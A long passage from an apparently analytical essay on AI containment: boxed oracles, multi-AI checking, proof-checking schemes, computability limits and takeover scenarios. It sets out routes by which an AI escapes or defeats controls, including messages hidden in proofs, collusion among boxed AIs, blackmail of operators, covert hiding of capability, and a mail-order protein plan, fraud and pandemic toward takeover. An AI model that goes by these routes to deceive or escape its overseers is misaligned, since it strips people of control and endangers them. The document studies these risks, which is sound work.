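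The room has to keep information in for the whole episode. In their sketch, the operator sits in a glass box inside two concrete boxes, with a near-vacuum between layers, and types by blocking laser beams with his hands. If air leaks into either vacuum, the computer's memory is erased and the whole apparatus blows up, killing the operator. They think his job would be much less dangerous than coal mining and that a large company could afford the setup.

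Cohen and colleagues point out a gap in their own argument. BoMAI has to learn how its rewards work, and it could conclude either that its reward is whatever the operator types or that it is whatever number ends up stored in the computer's memory. Both theories fit everything it sees as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. But an agent that believes the second might trick the operator into starting a process, after he leaves, that changes the stored number.

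Their solution is to make BoMAI prefer theories that use little memory to predict what happens during an episode. A theory's starting probability is proportional to β^ℓ, where ℓ is the number of memory cells it uses and β is a number between 0 and 1. If β is 0.1, a theory that uses ten more cells than another starts out ten billion times less likely, other things being equal. A theory in which the outside world affects the current reward has to model the outside world as well as the room during the episode. This should take more memory than a theory in which only the room matters, because that theory doesn't have to model the outside world until the episode is over.

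Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor. The mentor is a second person who chooses BoMAI's actions in some early episodes, and BoMAI consults the mentor less and less. Their safety result is that, as β approaches zero, the probability approaches 1 that BoMAI always plans with a "benign" theory from some episode onward. In a benign theory, nothing the agent does to the outside world during an episode can change that episode's reward.

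These results depend on the true description of the world, and of the mentor's behaviour, being among the possibilities BoMAI considers. To ensure this, the agent has to consider an enormous range of complete simulated worlds, which makes the algorithm impossible to run in practice. The results also require that nobody has tampered with the computer, and that any sufficiently accurate description that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one.

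The evidence for the memory assumption is thin. Cohen and colleagues looked at programs that had done well on ten simulated control tasks, and found that those for larger tasks tended to use wider neural networks. The network for a task with two variables had 20 units in its widest layer, while the networks for two tasks with 24 variables had 400 and 1,600. This supports the idea that modelling more takes more memory, but it doesn't test whether modelling a room plus the world takes more memory than modelling the room alone. The journal version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), tightened the definition of memory so that moving information into a theory's program no longer avoids the penalty. It still described the evidence as preliminary.

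The safety result also doesn't establish when BoMAI becomes safe. For the period before that point, the 2019 paper argues informally that an agent can learn within a few episodes that opening the door stops its reward, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. That seems plausible for an agent that starts out ignorant, but less so for one that already knows a great deal about people.

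Even a perfectly unambitious BoMAI could mislead the operator, since it earns its reward by being convincing. Cohen and colleagues suggest asking it in a later episode for the best argument against its own proposal. They take more seriously the possibility that BoMAI might blackmail the operator by threatening to cause damage outside unless it gets full reward. Because it doesn't care about the outside world, it would have no reason to call off the threat. But they argue that it could carry out the threat only through the operator, who could go home and do nothing. This assumes that the operator knows which of his actions would do the damage.

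### Superintelligences that check one another

*Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (Negozio, 2025) describes a design in which the AIs still want to leave, but honesty is meant to be their best way out. Several very different superintelligences sit in separate boxes and can't talk to people or to each other. Through a shared, recorded interface, each can ask to modify itself, submit a proof that its goals are now safe, and judge the others' requests and proofs without seeing their judgments. Correct judgments earn reputation. The operators release an AI when it has a high reputation and several other high-reputation AIs have accepted its proof.

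No human checks the proofs, so the protocol needs another way to decide which judgments are correct. Negozio compares this to the problem of a professor whose students say they missed an exam because of a flat tyre. The professor asks each student separately which tyre it was, and honest students give the same answer without trying to. The protocol looks for the largest group of AIs that keep agreeing with each other and takes its majority view as the truth.

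If two honest AIs each make independent mistakes on 10% of items, they agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Negozio assumes that any pair with a dishonest member agrees only by chance, half the time. With ten AIs and 500 items, his formula then gives at least a 99.5% chance of identifying exactly the honest ones.

The argument depends almost entirely on the coin-toss assumption, which looks wrong for the AIs that matter most. An AI could judge honestly for years to build a reputation and then lie about one proof, and its record would look like an honest AI's. Dishonest AIs could also settle on the same lie without communicating, for example by approving any proof from an AI likely to free them in return. To prevent collusion, Negozio relies on large rewards for reporting hidden messages, but an AI that gains from a secret message may choose not to report it.

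He concedes other limits. He doesn't explain how to build superintelligences that differ enough from each other or how to box them, and running many of them would take a lot of computing power. More boxes also mean more chances of an escape. If each of ten boxes had an independent 5% chance of failing, the chance that at least one failed would be about 40%. If no AI can make its own goals safe, the protocol runs forever without releasing anything.

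### Whether designers can give an AI such goals

The main objection to all these designs is that they assume we can control what the AI wants, which nobody knows how to do. Yudkowsky made this point in *Dreams of Friendliness* about a cruder proposal, an AI with an infinite penalty for affecting the world except through its answers. Such an AI could never avoid the penalty, because even a spinning hard drive has a tiny gravitational effect on everything nearby. He thought an oracle might be possible, but that getting it to answer questions "the way the programmers meant them" was a large part of the original problem.

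The later designs do better here because they only stop rewarding the AI at a certain moment, and "reward from this episode" is far easier to write down than everything people value. The AI doesn't have to avoid affecting the world or recognize which effects people would mind. When a commenter on *Oracle paper* asked whether Armstrong was just assuming the AI would "play nice", he replied that people give the oracle its reward function, so in theory they can make it care only about the current episode, and can train it that way too.

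I find this reply convincing for BoMAI, whose goal is a line in its definition.

The case is weaker for an AI that developers train instead of specifying line by line. They can choose what to reward during training, but they have no simple way to tell what the finished system is pursuing. A system rewarded separately for each episode might still have come to care about something that lasts beyond the episode.

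Self-improvement makes this harder. Yudkowsky noted that an oracle built from a seed AI would have to make perhaps a billion changes to its own code and still only answer questions at the end. A short-sighted AI has little reason of its own to keep its successors short-sighted, since their behaviour falls outside the current episode. BoMAI avoids the problem by using a fixed algorithm, so the proof doesn't cover a seed that rewrites itself.

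Another commenter on *Oracle paper* described how an oracle could regain an incentive to escape even if its goal is exactly right. It might reason that other oracles think as it does, so if it gives an answer designed to free oracles, earlier ones probably did too, and one of them may already be free and about to rescue it before it shuts down. Its answer wouldn't cause the rescue, but would be evidence that one was coming. Whether a superintelligence would act on such evidence depends on how it makes decisions, which the reward formula doesn't determine.

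Negozio's protocol requires less control over the AIs' goals, but it still requires some. His proof assumes that at least two AIs are honest from the start, and the incentives work only on AIs that want to be released and are willing to wait.

### Whether limited answers can compete

A commenter on *Dreams of Friendliness* argued that an AI that only gives advice has to wait for people to act on its advice, so someone with fewer scruples would soon overrun its owners with a robot army. The owners' AI would be "screaming to be let out of its box" because that would be the only way to save them.

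Each design limits the AI's usefulness differently. The counterfactual oracle can answer many questions at once, at any length, but only where an automatic system can later measure the correct answers. It could forecast next year's harvest but not run a farm. The low-bandwidth oracle can only choose from options that people have already thought of. Negozio's AIs do nothing useful until the operators release one, so his protocol is a way to make a superintelligence safe to release, and offers little to a developer who needs results sooner.

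BoMAI has the best claim to be competitive. It can attempt any task that fits into one session with an operator who can judge the result, and Cohen and colleagues expect it to become vastly better than people at such tasks. They suggest that, with enough relevant data on cancer, it could propose groundbreaking research even if its mentor knew little about the disease. But it couldn't run the experiments, and it would earn the same reward for a proposal that only looked groundbreaking to the operator.

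Another commenter replied to the robot army scenario more generally, arguing that if AI researchers can't cooperate, attempts to build AI with safe goals will fail too, and if they can, they could agree to build only oracles. Someone answered that nobody knows in advance which few researchers would need to join the agreement.

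## The case that containment fails once the AI outgrows its builders

Drexler wanted to confine superhuman machines and use their results. Vinge answered in 1993 that confinement was "intrinsically impractical", because a mind much faster than its guards would find a way out. Later critics added that people can't benefit from an AI without giving it influence over the world, that no program can reliably tell which AIs are dangerous, and that developers won't accept strict containment even if it works. These four arguments are largely independent, so each needs its own answer.

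### Thinking a million times faster than the guards

Vinge asks his readers to imagine being locked in their own homes with little access to outside data, while their captors think a million times more slowly than they do. He has little doubt that the prisoners would find a way to get free within what to them would be some years, and to the captors a very short time.

| Time for the guards | Time for the AI |
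|---|---|
| One second | About 12 days |
| One minute | About 1.9 years |
| One day | About 2,700 years |
| Three weeks | About 57,000 years |

If an AI thinks a million times faster than its guards, the two minutes a guard takes to read a page of its advice give it the equivalent of nearly four years to plan what to write next. But information from outside arrives no faster than before. If the guards need a month to build and test a device it has suggested, it waits the equivalent of about 82,000 years for the result. On the same scale, a guard who types 200 characters a minute gives it one character every three and a half days.

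In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argues that the theoretical limit on what an AI could learn from a little information is very high. Each bit can rule out at most half of the probability spread over the remaining explanations, so twenty bits can pick out one explanation from about a million equally likely ones, but no more than that, however long the AI thinks. Twenty bits is less than three typed characters, so an AI could in principle learn far more from a few pages than any person would. The information still has to be relevant, since an AI would learn very little about the lock on the laboratory door from a page about protein chemistry.

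Extra thinking time helps an AI most when it already has the relevant information. Suppose the door has a random 40-bit password and accepts one guess per second. Guessing it would take about 17,000 years of real time on average, however fast the AI thinks. But if the AI has the lock's source code, it can spend centuries of its own time looking for a flaw before making a single attempt. An AI developed in an empty virtual world would have very little relevant information, whereas one that learned from the internet starts with most of what people have written about locks, software and guards.

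Owners can also slow the AI down by limiting its power, but Vinge's case rested only partly on speed. He expected that a mind that was merely fast would "probably burn out in a few weeks" of outside time, and he thought people should base their predictions on minds that were better as well as faster. To illustrate the difference, he imagined a sped-up dog's mind that thinks for a thousand years without a human insight. He added that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up. A seed AI would rewire itself in this way.

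This makes the argument stronger but harder to assess, because Vinge's figures apply to a human mind running fast, and nobody knows how to calculate what a better mind could do with the same limited information. The speed argument seems weak to me for a system that knows almost nothing about its surroundings. But if the system knows a great deal and can study the software around it, guards should assume it will find any flaw that a large team of experts could find in several lifetimes.

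### A safe machine that nobody can use

The two versions of Vinge's paper differ in how the prisoner escapes. In the *Whole Earth Review* version, the prisoner comes up with a way to escape. In the original, the prisoner gives the captors "helpful advice" that also happens to set the prisoner free. Escaping through advice doesn't depend on how fast the prisoner thinks, because the captors are keeping the prisoner for the advice.

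Yudkowsky and Soares describe a problem that arises as soon as people act on the AI's advice, even if nobody ever opens the box, in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page that accompanies their 2025 book. The AI's builders could refuse all its advice, but then it would be useless to them, which is why Fabulich compares such an AI to a giant space heater.

Suppose that developers let an AI talk to one person, Alice, in the hope of getting new technology. To build something that no human could have designed, Alice has to carry out many steps that she doesn't fully understand. Yudkowsky and Soares say that Alice then serves as the AI's arms and legs. This is so even if she can't be bribed and never considers releasing the AI, because she still builds what it tells her to build.

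The argument depends on how well Alice can check the AI's work. She can measure a delivery route to see whether it is shorter, but if she asks for a new kind of molecular machine, she may have no idea what else it does. Yudkowsky and Soares compare her to someone inspecting a machine built by an advanced alien race that has a strong incentive to trick people.

People can test inventions they don't understand. Doctors used many drugs safely before anyone knew how they worked, because trials had shown what the drugs did. Trials are good at finding accidental faults, but a hostile AI could design a fault that appears only after the trial ends. Testing therefore reduces the danger without removing it, and it helps less the further the AI is ahead of its testers. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that using the AI at all means giving up the safety of containment. That seems too strong for modest inventions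 but about right for a machine whose workings nobody can follow.

People also disagree about what counts as useful. A hospital would consider an AI useful if it produced a new antibiotic. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky sets a much higher standard, which he calls a "pivotal act": something big enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His example, which he says he doesn't recommend, is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that run most AI. He thinks any AI weak enough to be safe is too weak for a task like this. A sponge is safe too, he writes, but building one doesn't stop a rival laboratory that catches up six months later. By this standard, a boxed AI that cured cancer would still have failed. Someone who expects governments to deal with the rivals can agree with him about the danger and still consider that AI useful.

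### Answers that a machine can check

If the trouble is that Alice can't check the AI's work, she could restrict it to work she can check. The best candidates are formal proofs, because a small, simple program can check a proof line by line and reject any invalid step. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, call mathematical proof humanity's most powerful tool for controlling advanced AI. However intelligent a system is, it can't prove something false, and checking a proof takes little computation.

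But a correct proof isn't always safe to read. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave the example of an AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a then unproven conjecture about prime numbers. A theorem usually has a vast number of valid proofs, so the AI could choose one whose steps also spell out a threat or some other message that gets it more influence.

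Christiano tried to prevent the AI from choosing which proof its owners received. A filter would withhold the proof and report only whether the AI had found one. The owners would ask whether there was a proof of a certain length, repeating the question until they knew the length of the shortest one. Then they would ask for its digits one at a time. A fresh copy of the AI would answer each question, and they would destroy any copy that failed. They would get the shortest proof, or the first alphabetically if several were equally short, regardless of which one the AI preferred. He estimated that a more efficient version could extract a proof a trillion digits long with about 80 questions.

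Commenters pointed out that a copy that could find a short, harmless proof might say that it couldn't and accept its own destruction, so that a later copy could deliver a longer proof with a message in it. Christiano added a note to his post saying that the scheme "doesn't work at all".

*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* (2022), a reply to *AGI Ruin*, partly solves this problem with interactive proofs, in which a weak but honest checker puts random questions to a powerful prover that it doesn't trust. The checker can then confirm negative claims as well, such as "there is no shorter proof", so a copy of the AI can't pass off a false "no" as true. It can still refuse to answer, though. By choosing which questions to answer, the AI could steer its owners towards a plan of its own, and twenty such choices carry twenty bits of information. The post treats this as a possibly fatal problem.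 It suggests, as one remedy, that the owners choose their questions in advance, so that a refusal doesn't change what they ask next.

According to the same post, an AI of this kind could prove theorems, design hardware and software to a specification, find security flaws and break codes. People can state all of these problems in exact mathematical terms, which isn't true of most problems. *A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle* proposed a longer list of uses. A commenter objected that stating many of them formally might itself take a strongly superhuman intelligence. The author conceded that only two or three were likely to be practical soon, but said this was still more than none.

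Formal proofs offer a way out of the dilemma, but only for problems that people can specify. A proof shows only that a design meets its specification. If the specification requires only that a program sort a list correctly, a program that also sends a copy of the list to a stranger still meets it. Nobody can yet write a specification for "this drug does patients no harm", so Alice's main problem remains in medicine and most engineering.

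### What the computability proof rules out

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that a perfect checker of the AI itself, rather than of its answers, is mathematically impossible. Their proof builds on the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can answer this correctly in every case. If one could, someone could write a second program that used the first to predict its own behaviour and then did the opposite, which would make the prediction wrong.

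Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as a rule that blocks a program whenever it would harm people and lets it run otherwise. Such a rule needs a checker, Harm(R, D), that always says correctly whether program R will do harm when it receives input D. The proof then takes four steps:

1. Suppose that Harm exists and works for every program and every input.
2. Take any program T with any input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I in isolation and then, if T ever stops, does something harmful.
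3. The new program is harmful if T stops, and harmless if T runs for ever.
4. Harm would therefore reveal whether T stops. Since it would do this for every T and I, it would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So Harm can't exist.

To apply this to a superintelligence, they assume that it can run any program and that its input is as complex as the state of the world. They conclude that nobody can compute a solution to the containment problem.

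The proof correctly shows that no checker can work for all possible programs, but it doesn't show that any particular program is beyond checking. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and finishes, whose behaviour anyone can predict. Similarly, no method can settle every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras's theorem. Even Yampolskiy, who thinks that people can't contain powerful AI, notes that the result holds only for arbitrary programs. Alfonseca and colleagues themselves write that no *single* algorithm solves every instance, and that approximate methods might bring the error rate as low as anyone likes, though never to zero.

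To close this gap, they assume that a superintelligence can run any program. CSER replies that builders could design an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, since the problems people want it to solve aren't arbitrary. A person with paper and a pencil could also work through any program by hand, and nobody concludes from this that people are unpredictable in principle. But CSER accepts that a complex AI may be very hard to predict in practice, and calls this a great potential source of risk.

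Alfonseca and colleagues also set a strict standard for the checker, which must block everything harmful and allow everything harmless. A more cautious checker could refuse anything that looks doubtful. Pérez-Acle (2026) examines this difference in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*. His example is a program that looks for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and does something forbidden if it finds one. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody had proved when he wrote. A perfect checker would have to settle the conjecture, but a cautious one can refuse the program without doing so.

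A cautious safety test rejects some systems that are safe. Pérez-Acle measured this effect on small simulated machines, where a very simple test accepted about 72% of the safe machines with three internal states but only 47% of those with five. Engineers accept this tradeoff in real systems. The Linux operating system, for example, lets users add small programs to its core only after a verifier has proved them safe, and it rejects safe programs that the verifier can't handle.

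Pérez-Acle also ran 2.2 million random programs to see how often undecidability causes trouble. About 1.6% of them took the forbidden action, and watching each program for 128 steps caught every violation. He then wrote programs to fool particular checkers. Seven of his eight checkers took short cuts, and each of them failed every time against the program aimed at it. The eighth, which ran each program for the full permitted time, was never wrong. He concludes that the obstacle is "adversarial rather than typical". This is reassuring for ordinary programs, but a superintelligence that wants to get out would be the adversary, so its guards couldn't rely on how well a checker does on average and would have to refuse anything they can't confirm is safe.

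A certificate that an AI is safe may also stop being valid once the AI improves itself. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that people can check a fixed, finite system at one moment, though this may take an impractical amount of computation. He proves that no algorithm can always tell whether a safe system will still be safe after it next changes itself. He concludes that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can keep its certificate.

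The conclusion goes further than the proof, which again covers all possible systems at once. Builders could put a fixed checker outside the AI that installs a new version only with a proof that the version keeps the safety property. The AI could still change, but it would lose every improvement it couldn't prove safe, and for a seed AI those losses might be severe. The builders would also have to define the safety property exactly, which brings back the specification problem.

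### Proving things about the box

A box that only restricts what an AI can do doesn't depend on predicting the AI's behavior. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) applies this idea to AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions on computers. A layer of ordinary software between the AI and the outside world receives each request and decides whether to act on it. Moon and Varshney treat the AI as a source of completely arbitrary requests and prove that no sequence of them can make the layer break its rules.

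For example, a rule might say that an agent can delete files only in one folder. The layer checks the folder's name on every request, and the proof covers every request the agent could make, so the agent's intelligence and goals make no difference. Moon and Varshney proved such a result for PocketFlow, a very small program for running agents, and used a computer to check the steps. This doesn't require solving the halting problem, because the proof is about the layer and not the AI.

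The guarantee holds only if every effect the AI has on the world goes through the layer. Moon and Varshney leave out flaws in the hardware and the operating system, which a superintelligence might find. They also leave out the content of the AI's messages, so their method can't tell whether a message is true or deceptive. An agent that obeyed every rule about files could still send Alice the plans for a dangerous machine. The computability argument is therefore a weak objection to boxes, but refuting it doesn't show that people can safely use what a boxed AI produces.

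### Whether developers would use a box

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers won't keep an AI in a box. They recall sceptics telling them fifteen years earlier that nobody would be foolish enough to give an advanced AI much freedom. Since then, companies have connected their AIs to the internet, let them run code and given them access to people's email, photos and calendars, because connected products make more money. The two writers argue that if one company held back, a more reckless one would take its place.

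Vinge had expected this in 1993. He thought the economic, military and even artistic advantages of automation were so compelling that a ban would only ensure that someone else developed it first. He applied the same reasoning to rules built into the AI's mind, since rules strict enough to be safe would make it clearly less capable than an unrestricted rival.

The prediction fits the way companies use agents in 2026. Moon and Varshney write that agents are taking increasingly consequential actions on real systems. They want to prevent failures such as unauthorized network traffic, irreversible payments, deleted files and altered databases, which nobody would need to worry about if agents worked behind an air gap. They also describe developers' precautions, such as running agents inside sandboxes and having one AI review another's work. Babcock and colleagues would call this light or medium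 containment. Developers give agents many kinds of access to the outside world because customers pay for what the agents do with it. Several agents got past their limits in 2026, as a later section describes.

This is good evidence about commercial products, but weaker evidence about how a laboratory would treat a superintelligence. People can usually fix the mistakes today's agents make, so weak containment does fairly little harm. A laboratory could also sell connected agents while keeping a much stronger system under strict isolation. But a company in a race would be tempted to use its strongest system to design the next one. That work requires the AI to write and run code on powerful computers, which is also what a seed AI needs to improve itself.

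The commercial argument, if right, shows only that developers will choose not to contain their AIs, and governments can change that choice. If the law required every company to use the same expensive containment, no company would lose customers to a rival by using it. Yudkowsky doubts that this would be enough. In *AGI Ruin* he estimates that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, because the chips are everywhere and the algorithms keep improving. He thinks an agreement among the big developers would only delay an uncontained superintelligence, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped everywhere. Babcock and colleagues would still value a delay, since they want containment only until developers have tested their AIs and given them safer goals. Whether the delay would be long enough depends on how quickly developers can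 do that work, and nobody has a good estimate.

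## The case that an escaped AI would need little human help

Yudkowsky and Bostrom have argued since the 1990s that a superintelligence would not need human workers for long. In their account, it could get a few people to do simple work without knowing its purpose, then use the results to build machines that did everything else. The human role in their scenarios has grown, from almost none in 1998 to one helper in 2008 and a great many in 2025, but the basic argument has stayed much the same.

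### Rapid infrastructure

In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) replied to the philosopher Max More, who expected AI to reach human level but doubted it would immediately leap far past it. Yudkowsky describes a seed AI by its intelligence, raw computing power and efficiency, meaning how much intelligence it gets from a given amount of computing power.

The AI can raise its intelligence and efficiency by rewriting its own code, but this doesn't increase its computing power. In the short term it has a fixed supply, at most that of the whole internet, and after that it has to wait for chipmakers to make better chips. Its power rises sharply only when it is intelligent enough to advance technology itself, by improving circuits, helping with nanomanufacturing or solving the protein folding problem (working out what shape a protein will take). Yudkowsky guessed that a seed AI would get stuck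 below human level, then shoot past it and stop at a level "sufficient for rapid infrastructure".

He didn't define rapid infrastructure there, but *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* defines it as any means of changing the outside world quickly and on a large scale. Its main example is molecular nanotechnology. He drafted the paper in August 2006 and published it as a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). The 1998 essay, subtitled "A Series of Educated Guesses", doesn't explain who would make the first improved circuits.

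Bostrom made the connection more directly in 1998, in his comment on Vinge's ideas. He thought superintelligence should quickly lead to nanotechnology, which would in turn provide the hardware for superintelligence. With nanotechnology alone, he thought, people would still have to design every complicated machine, and he expected several years to pass before nanotechnology made most things. With superintelligence alone, the world might still change radically in a very short time, though nothing would turn the Earth into a giant computer within days. Yudkowsky similarly doubted that a group that got nanotechnology first could use it to take over the world, because programming it would be too hard.

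Both men thought that designing things was the hard part of making them. If so, an AI that can design anything can already do most of what making it requires. This is easy to believe of software, where the finished design is the product, but less obvious for computer chips, because even a complete design is useless without a chip factory. Bostrom offered no argument for "quickly" in his comment beyond saying that it seemed so.

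### The mail-order scenario

In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky addresses the objection that a fast mind can act only as fast as the human hands it directs. He asks readers to imagine human civilization locked in a box, affecting the outside world only through mechanical arms that move a few thousandths of a millimetre per second. People would put all their ingenuity into finding the quickest way to build faster arms. He expects an AI that thinks much faster than people to do the same.

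He argues that both the fast mind and the fast arms are physically possible. Signals in the fastest nerve fibres travel at about 150 metres per second, a two-millionth of the speed of light, and nerve cells use over a million times the minimum energy that a computation requires at room temperature. Engineers could therefore, in principle, build a brain that ran a million times faster without making it smaller or colder. The arms could be fast because molecules interact in far less than a billionth of a second, and Drexler had analysed molecular manipulators that would perform more than a million operations per second. Such machines could also copy themselves, because atoms would give them a ready supply of identical parts.

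Yudkowsky then describes one way an AI might get from the internet to machines of this kind:

1. The AI solves the protein folding problem well enough to design proteins that do particular jobs.
2. It emails its designs to commercial laboratories that make such molecules to order and ship them.
3. It pays, blackmails or fools one person into receiving the parcels and combining the contents.
4. The proteins form a very crude molecular machine that can take instructions.
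5. The crude machine builds a better one, which builds a better one still, until the AI has molecular nanotechnology.

He thought the whole process might take about a week once the AI could do the first step. Some laboratories at the time advertised a 72-hour turnaround, so two rounds of orders would take six of the seven days, not counting delivery. That leaves almost no time to change a design that fails. A faster mind could check its designs more thoroughly during the week, but the parcels would not arrive any sooner. A later section covers the dispute over whether thinking can replace experiments.

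Each link assumes something different, and the support for them is very uneven.

| Link | What it assumes | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the proteins | The AI can start from a job and find proteins that will do it together | Real progress since 2008 on parts of the problem |
| Ordering them | Companies will make unfamiliar molecules for a customer they don't know | Laboratories already sold this service in 2008 |
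| Finding a helper | One person will follow instructions accurately without learning their purpose | People do odd jobs for strangers and fall for frauds every day |
| The first machine | The proteins assemble as predicted and obey instructions | Argument alone |
| Better machines | Each machine can build a better one, until no human help is needed | Argument alone |

The first link looks much less speculative now than it did in 2008. *AI Mostly Solves Protein Folding* (2020) reports that a system from DeepMind, a London AI company, had mostly solved the problem of predicting a protein's shape. The scenario also requires the reverse, finding a protein that does a given job. AI systems have since designed new proteins that attach to chosen targets. But a protein that sticks to a target is much simpler than a set of proteins that together make a programmable machine, so this progress supports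 the first link but does little to support the fourth.

Yudkowsky warns that every added detail makes a story less probable, even as it makes it more convincing. If each of the five links had an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones had held, the whole chain would work only about a third of the time. He answers that the AI doesn't depend on this one chain. He compares it to a hacker who combines several minor flaws to gain complete control of a computer system, and who looks for another flaw whenever someone fixes one. He calls the scenario "strictly something I am thinking of" and assumes that a mind with thousands of years to consider the problem would find something better.

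That is a good answer for the second and third links, because if one laboratory or helper refuses, the AI can try another. The answer is much weaker for the last two. The variations he suggests, such as faster couriers or some existing technology that works well with simple protein machinery, still rely on crude machines building better ones. If that can't be done quickly, changing the courier won't help.

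### Bostrom's four phases

Bostrom's 2014 book fits this scenario into a general account of how an AI could take over the world in four phases. In the first, programmers do most of the work of improving a seed AI, which can't yet do much for itself. In the second, an intelligence explosion makes the AI superintelligent. In the third, the AI prepares covertly. It hides how capable it has become, pretends to be docile, escapes its box if it is in one, and may gather money and computing power. In the fourth, it is strong enough to act openly and may start by killing everyone.

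An escaped AI has to deal with people mainly in the third phase. Bostrom lists three ways it could start to act on the physical world. It could hack and directly control robots and automated laboratories, persuade people to serve as its "legs and hands", or make money online and buy the services it needs.

He also lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take over: improving its own intelligence, strategy, manipulating people, hacking, technological research and making money. *Superintelligence 8*, a post for an online reading group on the book, explains that a superpower is an ability that substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilization combined. An AI wouldn't need all six at the start, because it could use one to get the others. For example, an AI that was extremely good at AI research could give itself the social skills it lacked.

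Bostrom reprints the mail-order scenario and thinks that only two of its steps would take more than human ability, designing the proteins and getting from the first crude machine to advanced ones. Ordinary swindlers can find a gullible person online, and a human came up with the plan itself. He concludes that "a single pair of helping human hands" would probably be enough to complete the covert phase. He argues that a superintelligence's power "resides in its brain, not its hands", so he doubts that drones, automated factories and electronic payments would change the outcome, though they might speed things up.

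If Bostrom is right, the number of robots in the world is a poor measure of how dangerous an escaped AI would be. But his claim depends on the same two steps that nobody has demonstrated. A single pair of hands is enough only if what those hands assemble can build everything else. Otherwise the AI needs more hands for longer, and robots and automated laboratories matter a great deal.

Bostrom's more general argument has the same weakness. He says that nobody should dwell on the details of a scenario, because a superintelligence could probably think of a better plan, so any scenario people come up with sets, at best, a minimum for what it could achieve. This is a reasonable way to think about a more capable opponent, but only if the scenario would work, since a plan that fails partway doesn't establish a minimum. Similarly, he argues that a superintelligence connected to a nanotechnology assembler,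 and with no intelligent opponents, could go on to acquire every other technology it wanted. That may well be true, but an escaped AI would have to get the assembler first, and people might be trying to stop it.

### A scenario with money and people in it

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, gives people a much larger role. In its story, a fictional company called Galvanic builds an AI called Sable. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares the book with a video retelling and quotes the original at length. Sable spends sixteen hours on a set of mathematics problems, running on 200,000 chips that share what they learn. If each step in its reasoning were one English word, a person would need 14,000 years to think them all. Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, which was unproved when the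 book came out, but chooses not to because a proof would attract too much attention.

Copies of Sable later break into Galvanic's computers and replace the smaller model the company is preparing with one Sable designed. After that, Sable relies mostly on familiar methods. According to Books That Slay's study guide, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies Summary and Analysis*, Sable can't yet redesign itself without risking a change in its goals, so it has to gain power in other ways. It influences millions of users, runs scams, does remote work, pays bribes, lobbies politicians and deals with criminal networks. It also encourages robotics and laboratory automation, and sabotages rival AI projects. Eventually it causes a pandemic, intending to weaken human control while leaving the infrastructure intact.

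That last aim suggests how much Sable depends on what people have built. The AI of 2008 could expect to have its own industry within a week, so it had little reason to look after power stations. Sable still needs power stations, and a great many people along the way.

This doesn't mean Yudkowsky had changed his mind about how little help a superintelligence would need. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares say they wanted "an especially slow and comprehensible scenario, among plausible scenarios". On another page, *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, they say they kept Sable relatively unintelligent for as long as possible. They could have had Galvanic tell Sable to improve itself, and the story would have gone straight from the AI's training to superintelligence. They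 call that version "entirely plausible". The website also describes the story's ending as their best guess about what is physically possible.

So the slow part of the story covers what an AI could do before it became superintelligent. In 2008 Yudkowsky scorned scenarios like this. He wrote that people tend to picture a hostile AI as a human genius who makes money on the stock market or leads a political movement, which makes a good story because the heroes still have a chance. Sable does many of the things such a genius might do, but on a scale no human could match.

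The 2025 scenario is more likely to work than the mail-order plan, since it relies on fraud, bribery and remote work, which require no new inventions. But it would also be easier to stop. It involves thousands of payments over months or years, so a bank or the police could notice it, or one of the criminals could talk.

Yudkowsky and Soares cite 6 August 1945, when the world learned that an atomic bomb had been dropped on Japan, to show that technology can advance in sudden leaps. The bomb is a good example of a surprise, but not of a project that needed little help, since the Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people. Most of them didn't know what they were building, which suggests that an AI might be able to hide the purpose of its work from its workers. But the size of the workforce is evidence against an AI being able to manage with a single technician.

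### A few people, for a short time

In every version where people help, most of them don't know what they are helping with, and the AI no longer needs them once it has its own machinery. Yudkowsky and Bostrom add that a few such people would be enough for a superintelligence. The slower story of Sable is consistent with this because Sable isn't yet superintelligent.

How long an escaped AI needs human help matters at least as much as how many people help it. Even the mail-order scenario needs many laboratory staff, couriers and power workers to cooperate unknowingly, but they only have to do their normal jobs for another week. If the AI took ten years to replace them, their refusal to work in the second year might defeat it.

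The AI would also try to avoid early detection. In *What's an example of how ASI takeover could occur?*, MIRI, the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, expects an artificial superintelligence (ASI) to avoid giving anyone cause for concern until it is confident of winning. MIRI considers it a mistake to assume that governments would have time to respond. Helpers like Alice, who hope that what they build will be useful, have no reason to raise the alarm.

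Secrecy would be much easier to maintain for a week than for ten years, so this part of the argument again depends on how quickly the AI can build its own machinery. The evidence that it could do this quickly comes mostly from biology and the history of our species.

### Machines that copy themselves

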